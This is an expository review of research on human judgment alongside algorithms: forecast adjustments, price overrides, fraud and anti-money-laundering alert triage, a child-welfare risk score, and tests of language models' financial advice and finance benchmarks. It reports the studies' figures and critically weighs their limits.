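The managers believed the system had made their forecasts more accurate, though they had no data to show it. They had lost the manual long before and had no training in statistical forecasting. In an earlier survey by Fildes and Goodwin, only 44 per cent of company forecasters said they checked whether their adjustments improved accuracy. Without such checks, bad habits can last for decades even when the outcomes are easy to see.

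The system probably stayed in use partly because it was flexible. Everyone could get the forecast they wanted from it, so nobody had a reason to complain. A more accurate system that allowed fewer changes might have met more resistance.

### Adjusting machine-learning forecasts

The pharmaceutical system and the four companies' records predate the spread of machine-learning forecasts, and the pooled study reuses data from earlier research. When a system only extends past sales, a planner who adjusts for a heatwave or a discount adds information the forecast lacks. Machine-learning systems often already include weather, prices and holidays, so the same adjustment may count the heatwave or discount twice.

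Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, found signs of this at a large European grocery retailer. They analysed 30 million forecasts from 2019, each for one product in one shop on one day. The university KLU reports in *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* that planners changed about 5 per cent of the forecasts and that about half of the changes helped. On average, planners did not improve accuracy. They tended to overcompensate for weather and discounts that the system had already accounted for. Large increases, such as doubling the forecast, were common and often wrong, while large cuts were rarer and more accurate.

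A success rate of one half is poor, given that the planners chose which forecasts to adjust. But when they had information that was unavailable to the system, such as news of a local event or a competitor's plans, the chance of improving the forecast rose above 70 per cent. If a quarter of the adjustments drew on such information, the rest would have helped only about 43 per cent of the time.

Planners may have left the other 95 per cent of forecasts alone because they trusted the system, or because they couldn't read millions of forecasts. They intervened more often on expensive products, which suggests that they were rationing their attention. The records can't show how many of the untouched forecasts planners would have improved with more time.

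McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, ran two laboratory experiments and analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI-based one. People reacted more strongly to errors when they believed the forecasts came from AI, even when the two systems performed identically. This resembles algorithm aversion, but participants did not reject the forecasts wholesale. They lowered forecasts that ran too high, raised those that ran too low, and made smaller changes as the system improved. The retailer changed its model and the label on it at the same time, so the evidence for an effect of the label alone comes from the laboratory.

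Researchers disagree about whether planners help more when demand is uncertain. In *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023) report from a retail field experiment that people added most to machine-learning forecasts when the horizon was long and uncertainty low, and least when the horizon was short and uncertainty high. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which uses data from another large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts by overriding them selectively when uncertainty was high or historical data were limited.

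Uncertainty may mean different things in the two studies. If daily umbrella sales vary at random, a planner can't predict the changes any better than a model can. If a rival shop is about to close, past sales are a poor guide, but a planner who has heard the news knows demand will rise. A company that tells planners to step in whenever the forecast is uncertain would have them do so in both cases, even though they can help only in the second.

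### Markdown prices at Zara

Pricing systems usually recommend the price itself, so a manager who disagrees has to reject it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied a system that the Spanish fashion retailer Zara uses to set prices in its end-of-season sales. In an earlier field experiment in all of Zara's Belgian and Irish shops, the new process raised clearance revenue by about 6 per cent (*Clearance pricing optimization for a fast fashion retailer*). Zara expected its managers to follow the recommendations willingly because their bonuses rose with revenue.

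Zara's managers followed the price recommendations less than the company had hoped. In the winter 2010 sales, managers adopted the recommended price in 61.0 per cent of cases in countries where Zara owned the shops, and in 46.4 per cent of cases in franchise countries. Both groups more often priced below the recommendation than above it. The typical recommendation was to keep the current price, while the typical manager cut it by about 20 per cent.

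Before they had the system, managers cut a price when the remaining stock looked likely to outlast the sale. The new system maximised revenue, which can mean leaving clothes unsold. Suppose a shop has 100 coats and would sell 70 of them at €60 or all 100 at €40. The higher price brings in €4,200 and the lower one €4,000, but a manager looking at the stock figure sees 30 unsold coats. The system's screen still displayed stock prominently. For each extra week the stock was likely to last, managers were about one percentage point more likely to reject the recommendation.

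When a product group had one more price to set, managers of Zara's own shops were 2.6 points more likely to depart from the recommendation, while franchise managers were 1.5 points less likely, though the second estimate is statistically weaker. Managers under pressure may fall back on an old rule of thumb or accept the recommendation, so a heavy workload doesn't necessarily increase reliance on advice. At Zara, the old rule included merging price categories to reduce the number of prices to set. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, who ran field experiments on managers' price interventions in 12 countries, also note that managers often charge uniform prices across markets.

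Zara changed the screen twice. In 2011 it added a revenue score, which was the sale's revenue as a share of what the stock would have earned at full price. This had no clear effect. In 2012 it showed each manager's score from the previous year beside the current one, which gave managers a way to interpret the current score. Franchise managers' use of the recommended prices then rose by 9 to 10 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own shops.

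All countries, including the comparison group, received the changes at the same time, so something else could have drawn the franchises closer to the rest. Adherence rose by 15 points among the franchise managers who had followed the system least and fell by 5 among those who had followed it most. Some of this shift would have happened without the new screen, because people with unusually low or high figures in one season tend to be closer to average in the next.

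Revenue improved as managers followed the system more, but Zara did not randomly choose whose overrides to honour. The study is therefore better evidence of why managers reject recommended prices than of how much revenue those rejections cost.

### Two experiments with spare parts

To measure the cost of overrides, a company has to honour some and ignore others at random. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, did this with an American car-parts retailer. Drivers won't wait for a part, and most parts sell so rarely that a shop turns over its stock about once a year. The retailer had built a tool that flagged poorly performing products for removal from particular shops, but its merchants, who choose the products it sells, rejected more than half of the suggestions.

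George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products. Randomly selected shops removed car parts as a tool advised, while others kept them because merchants had overridden the advice. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent overall but raised it by more than 23 per cent on new products. The losses on older products outweighed this gain because there were many more of them. The tool has no sales history for a new part, but merchants hear from suppliers how many of these parts car dealers are buying, since dealers handle most repairs while a car is under warranty.

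In a second experiment, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let merchants at a spare-parts chain change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used to calculate stock. The merchants' adjustments raised profit by an average of 4.92 per cent compared with automation alone.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
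| What merchants could change | The decision to remove a flagged part | The demand forecast behind the stocking decision |
| Average effect on profit | −5.77% | +4.92% |
| New products | Large gain | Large gain |
| Older products | Loss | Gain on high-margin parts, no clear effect on low-margin ones |

The stage at which merchants intervened could explain much of the difference. Suppose the algorithm would remove a part from 300 of 1,000 shops, but a supplier tells the merchant that demand will be a fifth higher than expected. If she can change the forecast, she raises it by a fifth, and the algorithm might find that 80 of the 300 shops should now keep the part. If she can only accept or reject the removals, she has to work out for herself which shops those are, and may simply keep the part in all 300. She has the same information in both cases, but in the second her judgment also replaces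 a calculation that the algorithm does better.

No experiment has randomly assigned the same merchants to change inputs or outputs, so other differences between the two experiments may also matter. The first experiment covered only products that the tool had flagged as poor performers, and keeping one meant defending an earlier choice. The retailer wondered whether pride motivated the vetoes. The product mix is a less likely explanation, since only 3 per cent of the 17,476 products in the second experiment were new.

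The second experiment's web appendix shows when an adjustment reduces error. Let *s* be the typical size of the algorithm's error and *a* the typical size of the merchant's adjustments, both measured as standard deviations. Let *r* be the correlation between the two, with an error counted as positive when the forecast is too high. After the adjustments, the variance of the error is

s² + a² + 2r·a·s

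which is smaller than s² only if r is below −a/(2s). If forecasts typically miss by 20 units and adjustments are typically 10, the correlation has to be below −0.25. It must be negative because a useful adjustment goes down when the forecast is too high. A merchant whose information is real but weak, giving a correlation of −0.1, makes the forecasts worse.

The spare-parts merchants passed this test comfortably. Their adjustments by themselves added 2,361 to the variance, but they offset enough of the algorithm's errors to remove 4,130. Hardly any of the improvement came from correcting forecasts that were too high or too low on average, which a simple statistical rule could have done without the merchants.

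### Why accuracy and profit can disagree

Forecast value added counts every unit equally, whatever the product is worth. Suppose a merchant raises the forecast for gearboxes from 10 to 12, and customers want 12. She also raises the forecast for pairs of wiper blades from 10 to 15, but customers want only 10. The total error grows from 2 units to 5, so the value added is −3. If the shop stocks what she forecasts, earns €100 on each gearbox and pays €2 to store each unsold pair of blades, her changes earn it an extra €200 and cost it €10.

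Real margins are almost as uneven. In the second spare-parts experiment, the tenth of products with the highest total margins brought in 62 per cent of all gross margin. According to the appendix, adjustments to these products produced about two thirds of the merchants' contribution to profit, and adjustments to the top fifth produced 97 per cent. In three of the lower-margin tenths, adjustments reduced profit. Yet merchants overrode forecasts for 79 per cent of low-margin older products and 82 per cent of high-margin ones. They could have skipped most of these overrides and kept nearly all of the added profit.

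Adjustments raised profit more for parts from large suppliers than for parts from small ones, but there was no clear difference in how much they improved forecast accuracy. One possible reason is that shops stock parts in whole units. Raising a shop's forecast from 0.3 to 0.4 of a part a year may not change what it stocks, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 may lead it to stock the part.

The older studies of planners measured forecast accuracy, so they don't show whether the planners cost their companies money. An upward adjustment that makes a forecast less accurate may still save money if a lost sale costs far more than an unsold item. That reasoning fails if the ordering system already adds safety stock to allow for the cost of running out, because the company then pays for extra stock twice for the same reason.

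### Letting the model weigh the planner's judgment

In all these studies, a person decided how far to move the system's figure. Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, tested Human-Guided Learning, a method that leaves that decision to the algorithm. Planners supply their judgment, and during training the algorithm repeatedly adjusts a weighted combination of that judgment and the model's predictions.

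In a simplified example, a planner has estimated before each promotion over two years how many extra jars she expects to sell. Her estimates average 500, and sales exceed the model's forecast by an average of 200. The model would learn to add about 40 per cent of her next estimate to its forecast. If her comments in ordinary months have had no connection with later sales, it would learn to ignore them. She no longer has to judge how much weight to give her own opinion, which people do badly, according to the adjustment records.

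Brau and colleagues compared the method with five others in a laboratory experiment and a field study. It was more accurate than four of them: letting people adjust the model's forecast, correcting human forecasts statistically, combining human and model forecasts, and using human judgment as another input to the model. It performed about as well as the fifth, Integrative Judgment Learning, and better in some circumstances. The value of human judgment to a company can therefore depend on how it enters the forecast.

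George Mason University's account suggests that the retailer in the first spare-parts experiment could divide the work differently. Merchants would choose which products to carry, using what they hear from suppliers, and the algorithm would decide how much stock each shop gets. This would also leave merchants far fewer decisions to make.

A trained weight depends on a stable record of the planner's past estimates. A new planner has no record, and an experienced one may start to inflate her estimates if she notices that the system discounts them. If she doubles her next estimate from 500 to 1,000 jars, a weight of 40 per cent adds 400 jars to the forecast instead of 200, and the model will need data from several more promotions to adjust the weight.

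## Studies of analysts who work with risk scores and alerts

A fraud analyst sees only the payments that a model has flagged, and most of them turn out to be legitimate. Banks look for money laundering in much the same way. The model therefore determines the mix of cases the analyst reviews. A demand planner, by contrast, has a forecast for every product and soon learns what customers bought.

### The alert queue

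A model gives every transaction a risk score, and those that score above a threshold go into a queue as alerts. An analyst opens each alert and either clears it or escalates it, for instance by blocking the payment or passing the case to a senior colleague.

Suppose a bank handles 100,000 transactions in a day, of which 100, or 0.1 per cent, are fraudulent. The model detects 90 per cent of the frauds and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of the 99,900 legitimate transactions. That produces 90 true alerts and 1,998 false ones, so only about one alert in 23 is for an actual fraud. Most alerts are false, even with a low false-alarm rate, because legitimate transactions outnumber frauds by 999 to 1.

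An analyst who handles 50 of these alerts a day will see about two frauds, and on roughly one day in nine she will see none. If she cleared every alert unread, she would be right 96 per cent of the time. Her attention fades, as it does when a system's errors are rare, but here she gets used to dismissing the system's output rather than accepting it. After a morning of correct dismissals, she can still clear a fraud. According to *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), industry analyses and qualitative studies often describe such queues in money-laundering control, where few alerts lead to a report of suspicious activity.

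The number of alerts matters as well as their mix. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) assumes that an analyst spends 20 minutes on each alert and works six productive hours per shift. At that pace, the 2,088 alerts would take 116 analysts one shift. In one of the paper's scenarios, an older rule-based system raises about 533,000 alerts a day, so analysts could only choose arbitrarily which ones to review.

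Such calculations rest on little data. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, assumes a median of six minutes per alert, for which it cites no public source. It also assumes that analysts stop 85 per cent of flagged payments by criminals who have taken over an account, but only 55 per cent of those that a victim was tricked into making, and that they wrongly refuse 3 per cent of flagged payments that are legitimate. Nobody has calibrated these rates to real analysts. Applied to the queue of 2,088 alerts, they mean that analysts would refuse about 60 legitimate payments and stop between 50 and 77 frauds, depending on the type of fraud.

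### Below the threshold

No analyst sees the ten frauds that scored below the threshold. The bank could lower the threshold, but if catching five more frauds raised the false-alarm rate from 2 to 5 per cent, the queue would grow from 2,088 alerts to 5,090. That is about 600 extra alerts for each extra fraud caught.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Singapore bank OCBC that looks for money mules, people whose bank accounts criminals use to move stolen money. The system scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases each week, but analysts can investigate only about 100, and the bank set the alert threshold with that limit in mind. In tests, about one in five known mules scored too low to raise an alert. The true share may be higher, because the researchers could only test the system on cases that someone had reviewed.

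Analysts at OCBC confirmed 89 per cent of alerts, compared with 61 per cent under the bank's earlier rules. Monthly alerts also rose from 211 to 302, so confirmed money mules roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269 a month. But an analyst who confirmed every alert without reading it would now be right 89 per cent of the time, and her mistakes would affect innocent customers. The 89 per cent is based on the analysts' own verdicts. If a hurried analyst confirms a wrong alert, it counts as a success for the system, and the bank later uses the verdict to retrain the model.

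### Scores and explanations in front of fraud analysts

Two experiments tested how a risk score, and an explanation of that score, affect an analyst's work. Both used past purchases from a large online retailer that automatically approves purchases with low scores (82.1 per cent of all purchases), automatically rejects those with very high scores (3.2 per cent) and has people review the ones in between.

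In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave three professional fraud analysts purchases from this middle band. The analysts judged 200 purchases from details such as addresses and payment history, then 200 with the model's score as well, and finally 300 with each of three methods of explaining the score. Each explanation listed the six facts that had moved the score most.

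In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the test with the same analysts and 500 purchases per condition. Half of the purchases in the 2021 experiment were fraudulent, but the new experiment kept fraud at its actual level of 15 per cent and let analysts escalate doubtful purchases, as they do at work.

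| | Jesus and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of purchases that were fraudulent | 50% | 15% |
| Accuracy without the score | 62.0% | 76.6% |
| Accuracy with the score | 51.0% | 82.2% |
| Accuracy with the score and an explanation | 56.5–59.7% | 80.9–83.2% |
| Seconds per purchase without the score | 59.5 | 79.2 |
| Seconds with the score | 44.6 | 51.3 |
| Seconds with the score and an explanation | 43.0–50.3 | 57.7–67.3 |

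The score made analysts faster in both experiments, but less accurate in the 2021 experiment and more accurate in the 2022 one. Explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy in 2021, though this could be chance. In 2022 they slowed analysts down with no measurable benefit.

The different fraud rates explain some of the contrast. In 2021, analysts without the score caught 36 per cent of the frauds and wrongly refused 16 per cent of the legitimate purchases. With 15 per cent fraud, those rates would give an accuracy of 77 per cent, almost exactly the 2022 figure. But for analysts with the score, the same calculation gives 72 per cent, well below the 82 per cent in 2022. The fraud rate can account for the low accuracy in 2021 but not for the harm the score seemed to do. With three analysts and a few hundred purchases, that harm may have been due to chance. Practice may also have affected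 the results, since the analysts always worked without the score first and saw the explanations last.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of how useful the analysts were. In the 2022 experiment, approving every purchase would have been right 85 per cent of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. But Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated that a missed fraud costs the retailer three times the value of the purchase, and a wrongly refused purchase 0.8 times. On 100 purchases of $100 each, approving everything would cost $4,500. Analysts with the score would miss about eight of the 15 frauds and refuse about ten of the 85 honest customers, which would cost roughly $3,100.

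The score itself made no significant difference on this measure. Analysts caught about half of the frauds with or without it. With the score, they mainly refused fewer legitimate purchases, a mistake that costs less than missing a fraud. Escalations fell from 5.9 to 2.2 per cent of purchases. The researchers counted each one as ten minutes, so the drop accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per purchase.

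Fewer escalations are an improvement only if the analysts had good reason to be more confident. They said they were sure of 12 per cent of their decisions without the score, 24 per cent with it and up to 36 per cent with an explanation. But the explanations did not improve their decisions. Analysts did about as well when the researchers replaced the explanations with random facts or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address. They rated this information as poor but did not escalate more often.

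### Explanations written by language models

Analysts at OCBC found charts of the factors behind each score slow to read, so Zhang and colleagues had a language model turn the ten most influential factors into a short written account. Analysts said the accounts made alerts easier to sort, but the bank did not compare analysts working with and without them. Independent evaluators gave the chosen model, one of three tested, 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy on 20 alerts. Errors across the three included overstating a factor's influence, occasionally tenfold, and misreading the ratio of money coming in to money going out.

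All 20 of those alerts concerned confirmed money mules, so the test did not cover wrong alerts. Suppose a pensioner sells her car and passes the money on to her son. Her account shows a sudden inflow and a quick outflow, and the system also tends to give older customers higher scores. The language model would produce a list of red flags with reasons, just as it would for a mule. An analyst might find that list harder to dismiss than a score alone.

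Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, tested a language model that investigates doubtful cases and gives its own verdict. The 60 test cases came from simulated mobile-money data. Half were fraudulent, and all had middling fraud scores. The language model could look up the transaction, the score and the main factors behind it, the accounts' other dealings and similar past cases. It judged 39 cases correctly, while labelling every case with a score of 0.5 or more as fraud got 43 right. The two methods disagreed on eight cases, and the language model was right about two of them. A difference this small could be chance, but the result gives no reason to think that the investigation helped.

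In all eight disagreements, the language model cleared a transaction that the simple rule would have flagged because, by its account, the transaction resembled a known legitimate case more closely than a known fraud. One of these transactions was a large withdrawal involving an account that had received money from nine senders. In its written rationale, the model noted the nine senders but wrongly concluded that the transaction was legitimate. The model could have referred any case to a person but never did.

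Sharma found that the wrong verdicts came with coherent arguments. He did not test human reviewers, so the experiment does not measure how many would have believed those arguments. But a reviewer who judged the eight rationales by how well they read would have struggled to tell the two good reversals from the six bad ones.

### Checking the cases a system has cleared

A system that clears alerts reduces the queue, but analysts don't see any fraud it clears by mistake. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) tested language models on alerts that arise when a customer's name resembles one on a sanctions list. The models left far less work for second-level reviewers than a fixed rule did, but they let through about 2 per cent of the listed people whom the rule had escalated. The paper recommends that people review the models' clearances rather than their escalations.

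A trial from a neighbouring field suggests that reviewers may be especially bad at that job. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), a study done for Microsoft, tested the company's tool for sorting emails that employees report as suspicious. Each of 167 professional security analysts judged 25 emails. Some saw the tool's verdicts and reasons, while a control group worked without them. The tool had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some by reversing a verdict and attaching a plausible justification.

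When the tool wrongly labelled a malicious email harmless, 46 per cent of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17 per cent of the control group. When it wrongly labelled a harmless email malicious, 54 per cent accepted the verdict, while 48 per cent of the control group made the same mistake unaided. The second difference was not statistically significant.

Their reliance was partly reasonable, because Bono had told them that "not malicious" verdicts were right 95 per cent of the time and "malicious" ones 80 per cent. They also agreed with correct "not malicious" verdicts 86 per cent of the time, while the control group reached the same conclusion in 65 per cent of cases. If the tool cleared 100 emails, five of them wrongly, analysts who saw its verdicts would miss 2.3 attacks and raise 13 false alarms at these rates. Analysts without the tool would miss 0.9 attacks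 and raise 33 false alarms. Analysts with the tool would therefore make fewer than half as many mistakes overall but miss almost three times as many attacks.

Bono concludes that firms should let the tool close these cases by itself. In the example, this would save about 84 minutes of work but let through all five attacks instead of 2.3. A firm with other defences against malicious emails might accept that trade-off, but a bank probably would not, because it can break the law with a single payment to a sanctioned person. This difference may explain why the two papers give opposite advice.

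### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault gave wrong risk scores to staff who decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse, which researchers could not ethically have done on purpose.

From August 2016, a model gave staff at the county's child-welfare hotline a score from 1 to 20 for most calls, based on official records about the family. If the model predicted a high enough risk that a child would have to leave home, the screen labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the screen sometimes showed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova calculated the correct scores and studied 11,802 calls from before and after the model's introduction.

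Staff did use the scores. They investigated about 45 per cent of calls before and after they had the scores, but afterwards chose more high-risk cases and fewer low-risk ones. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases that had the mandatory label, and 57 per cent of those that had it only because of the fault.

Staff compensated more strongly when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. The county then offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low and to 15 per cent of the other families investigated.

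Staff had heard the call, which was not used in the score. They could also open the county's records, which still had the correct values for the facts that the model had received as zeros. They had learned to read those records before the score was introduced, and newer colleagues might have done less well. The staff may not have noticed the fault, since the screen did not show what had gone into the score. They may instead have formed their own view of the family and given the number limited weight.

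The workers corrected only some of the errors and still investigated more than half of the wrongly labelled cases. Outside the highest range, they showed little sign of discounting scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues also compared decisions mainly with the recalculated score, which is itself a prediction. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites another study of the same tool, in which workers' overrides reduced racial bias in its recommendations.

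In a later trial, reported in *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly chose the families for whom teams in a Colorado county could see a similar score. Among 4,681 children, hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower when the score was available. Meeting notes suggest that the score, which summarised a family's history and ignored the current allegation, freed teams to consider how the allegation fitted that history. The teams did not achieve the reduction by investigating more high-scoring children. The effect on the researchers' combined measure of harm only narrowly reached statistical significance.

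### How far the result applies to financial risk

A loan officer who has met the applicant and has her bank statements is in a similar position to the hotline staff. If a data fault recorded six missed payments as zero, the statements might still show the rejected direct debits, and the officer could reach a sensible decision without learning that the score was wrong.

Most fraud analysts have less to go on than the hotline staff did. Only one in 23 of the cases in their queues may be fraud, whereas the hotline staff thought almost half of their calls worth investigating. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the retailer's model picked up the same signals as its analysts, which would explain why the score did not help them catch more fraud. An analyst whose screen draws on the same faulty data as the model will also see the same errors.

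She can get independent evidence by having someone contact the customer. At that retailer, this usually happens only after an analyst escalates a purchase, and the score cut escalations by more than half.

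## Tests of the financial advice that language models give

Whether a reviewer relies too much on a language model depends partly on how good the model's advice is. Researchers can check a fraud score against what later happened, but they rarely have a right answer to check a recommended portfolio against. A 40-year-old advised to keep 70 per cent of her savings in shares may lose money over the next decade even if the advice was sound. Researchers therefore test, for example, whether a model uses the facts it has about a client, or what would happen to someone who followed its advice for life.

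### Portfolios that follow one answer

Rules on investment advice require a recommendation to suit the client's age, income, time horizon, need for cash and willingness to take risks. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested whether OpenAI's models meet this standard. They invented 1,000 clients and varied their characteristics independently, so older clients were no richer on average than younger ones. GPT-4o and three sizes of the newer GPT-5.4 then divided each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency.

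The researchers trained a simpler statistical model to predict the recommendations from facts about the client, then looked at which facts mattered most to its predictions. The predictions explained 88 per cent of the variation in the share of money that GPT-4o recommended putting into equities (company shares). The client's stated risk tolerance also accounted for 88 per cent of the predictive weight. Ross and Lo use the term heuristic collapse for cases like this, where a decision that should depend on many facts comes to depend on one or two.

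The table shows how much weight risk tolerance carried in allocations to equities, and how similar each model's portfolios were across clients. Similarity is the overlap between two portfolios divided by their combined extent. If one client has 60 per cent in equities and 40 per cent in bonds, and another has the reverse, the overlap is 80 (40 + 40), the combined extent is 120 (60 + 60) and the similarity is 0.67.

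| Model | Weight of risk tolerance | With web search | Similarity across clients | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 81% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 62% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 63% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 51% | 0.36 | 0.43 |

Web search spread each client's money over more products, but the three GPT-5.4 models also gave different clients more similar portfolios.

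Risk tolerance can justifiably play a large role, since portfolio theory makes it a main reason to hold more or fewer shares. Ross and Lo also had no human advisers for comparison. Their stronger objection is that a client's willingness to take risks doesn't show whether she can afford the losses. A 62-year-old with few savings may describe herself as an aggressive investor and receive a portfolio that could ruin her retirement. The written rationale may still mention her age, so a reviewer who reads one recommendation at a time would struggle to notice that her age had hardly affected the portfolio.

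*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models for the same dependence by changing only the client's answer about risk. The study used data from 800 American households that had answered the same question in 2007 and 2009. In the full survey panel, 41 per cent of households gave a different answer the second time. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, recommended what percentage to hold in stocks for each answer. When the household's answer had changed, the recommendation moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Asking a model the same question twice moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

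Some movement is reasonable, because people who give different answers do differ in their attitude to risk. To estimate how much, the researchers treated each answer as a true attitude plus noise. The two answers had a correlation of 0.47, and facts such as age and wealth predicted 21 per cent of the variation in the answer. The part of an unexpected answer that reflects attitude is then

(0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

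If a client's answer moves by one level on the four-level scale, an adviser should therefore move her estimate of the client's attitude by only a third of a level. Bakshi and colleagues calculate that this discount would shrink the swings in the models' advice by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3. Some attitudes probably did change, since the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two surveys. But the advice swung about as much in a separate test based on answers given six months apart, with no crisis in between.

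Warning the models that the answer was unreliable had a drawback, because they then moved cautious clients towards an average portfolio. People unwilling to take any risk received 22 per cent stocks instead of 4. Asking the client a clarifying question worked better. In a scripted test, it cut the average swing from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client corrected the answer, and the models still adjusted their advice when the client confirmed a real change.

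### A lifetime of following the advice

For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances and write requests for advice on spending and investing. They then simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22 to 89.

Each year, a simulated person sends GPT-5.2 a request that a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status wrote, with the figures changed to match the simulated person's own. GPT-5.2 replies in ordinary prose, and a second model converts the reply into amounts to spend and invest. The simulation then draws that year's pay, job changes and market returns at random, and the results determine the figures in the next request.

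The advice was sound on the broad questions. About a third of the respondents owned no shares, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. Nearly all the simulated people came to own shares, mostly through diversified funds, and virtually all had more than $10,000 by age 30. A person with no savings who ignored such advice because it came from a machine would probably be relying on it too little.

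The advice was weaker on finer points. When simulated people lost their jobs and about half their income, the model recommended cutting spending by a similar percentage, even though they had savings for such an emergency. More than 98 per cent of the withdrawals it recommended in retirement were at or below 4 per cent of wealth, a popular rule of thumb. It also rarely suggested selling shares after a price rise to restore the intended mix of investments.

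The researchers also calculated how patient someone would have to be to choose these savings herself. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, the weight a person puts on next year's well-being relative to this year's. It is normally slightly below 1, but the advice implied 1.034, which gives next year more weight than this one. When the researchers replaced people's own requests with a structured one that stated all the relevant facts, the factor fell to 0.990 and spending became steadier after job loss, but the portfolios still drifted. The weakness therefore came partly from people's requests and partly from the model.

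### Professionals and models with the same clients

*Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) compared ChatGPT and Gemini with 190 advisers from private banks in Western Europe. The advisers had chosen one of seven portfolios, ranked from safest to riskiest, for each of ten fictional wealthy clients. Their average choice was 3.68. When the prompt left out information about the human advisers, ChatGPT's average choice was 0.19 steps safer than theirs and Gemini's was 1.15 steps safer.

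Under the paper's assumptions, one step lowers the expected return by about 1 percentage point a year. If Gemini's caution lowers the return from 6 to 4.8 per cent, €100,000 grows to about €255,000 over 20 years instead of €321,000. The paper gives conflicting estimates of the loss. Its abstract gives 1 to 7 per cent of final wealth, while its introduction gives 49,000 for every 100,000 invested with Gemini and 7,900 with ChatGPT. The loss of about €66,000 in the example above is much closer to the introduction's figure for Gemini.

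The professionals' average is also an imperfect benchmark. Advisers who held more shares themselves tended to have clients who held more, which suggests that advisers partly recommend what they like. The advisers also made their choices in late 2019 and early 2020, so the models are being compared with advice from several years earlier.

The models distinguished less between clients than the professionals did. Bakshi and colleagues found large swings, but their task was different. Their households had already chosen an answer about risk, while the professionals and models here had to judge fictional clients' attitudes from descriptions of their lives. A model may react strongly to a stated attitude but stay near the middle when it has to infer one.

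### Scores on analysts' work

Benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) cover the research behind a recommendation. Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026) tests models on tasks for a junior investment-banking analyst. *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) covers more of an investor's work, including the search for promising companies. *BigFinanceBench* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) scores each step of an analysis as well as the answer.

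| Benchmark | Date | Best score | What the tasks leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent v2, Vals AI | 29 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon, 65.4% | Questions with more than one defensible answer |
| *FrontierFinance* | August 2026 | Samaya's own system, 56.0%; best general model, Claude Fable 5, 49.2% | Forecasts and sources behind a paywall |
| *BigFinanceBench* | June 2026 | 58.8% | Questions on which experts disagree, and private databases |

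Vals AI gives no points to an answer that misses an essential fact but takes off only some points for a missing minor detail, so a score of 65 per cent does not mean that 65 per cent of a model's memos are right. Scores also depend on the choice of questions. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.4 per cent on the previous version of Vals AI's test and 51.5 per cent on the harder v2. *BigFinanceBench* uses questions that experts wrote to be difficult for current systems, so its scores probably understate how well models do on routine work.

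Results by type of task are more useful to a firm deciding where to rely on a model. On Finance Agent v2, the best model scored 84.8 per cent on analysing a company's earnings but only 34.5 per cent on financial modelling, such as valuing a company from its projected cash flows. In *FrontierFinance*, the best systems reached 33 per cent on finding companies that meet a set of conditions.

Commercial interests and automated grading are further reasons for caution. Samaya created *FrontierFinance*, the benchmark its own system leads, and other language models graded the answers in all three tests. In *IPO Finance Agent* (2026), a test about SpaceX's share offering, the top four models scored between 77.2 and 79.8 per cent. The grader, GLM-5.1, belonged to the same family as the winner, GLM-5.2. Related models may share mistakes, which the grader would then mark as correct.

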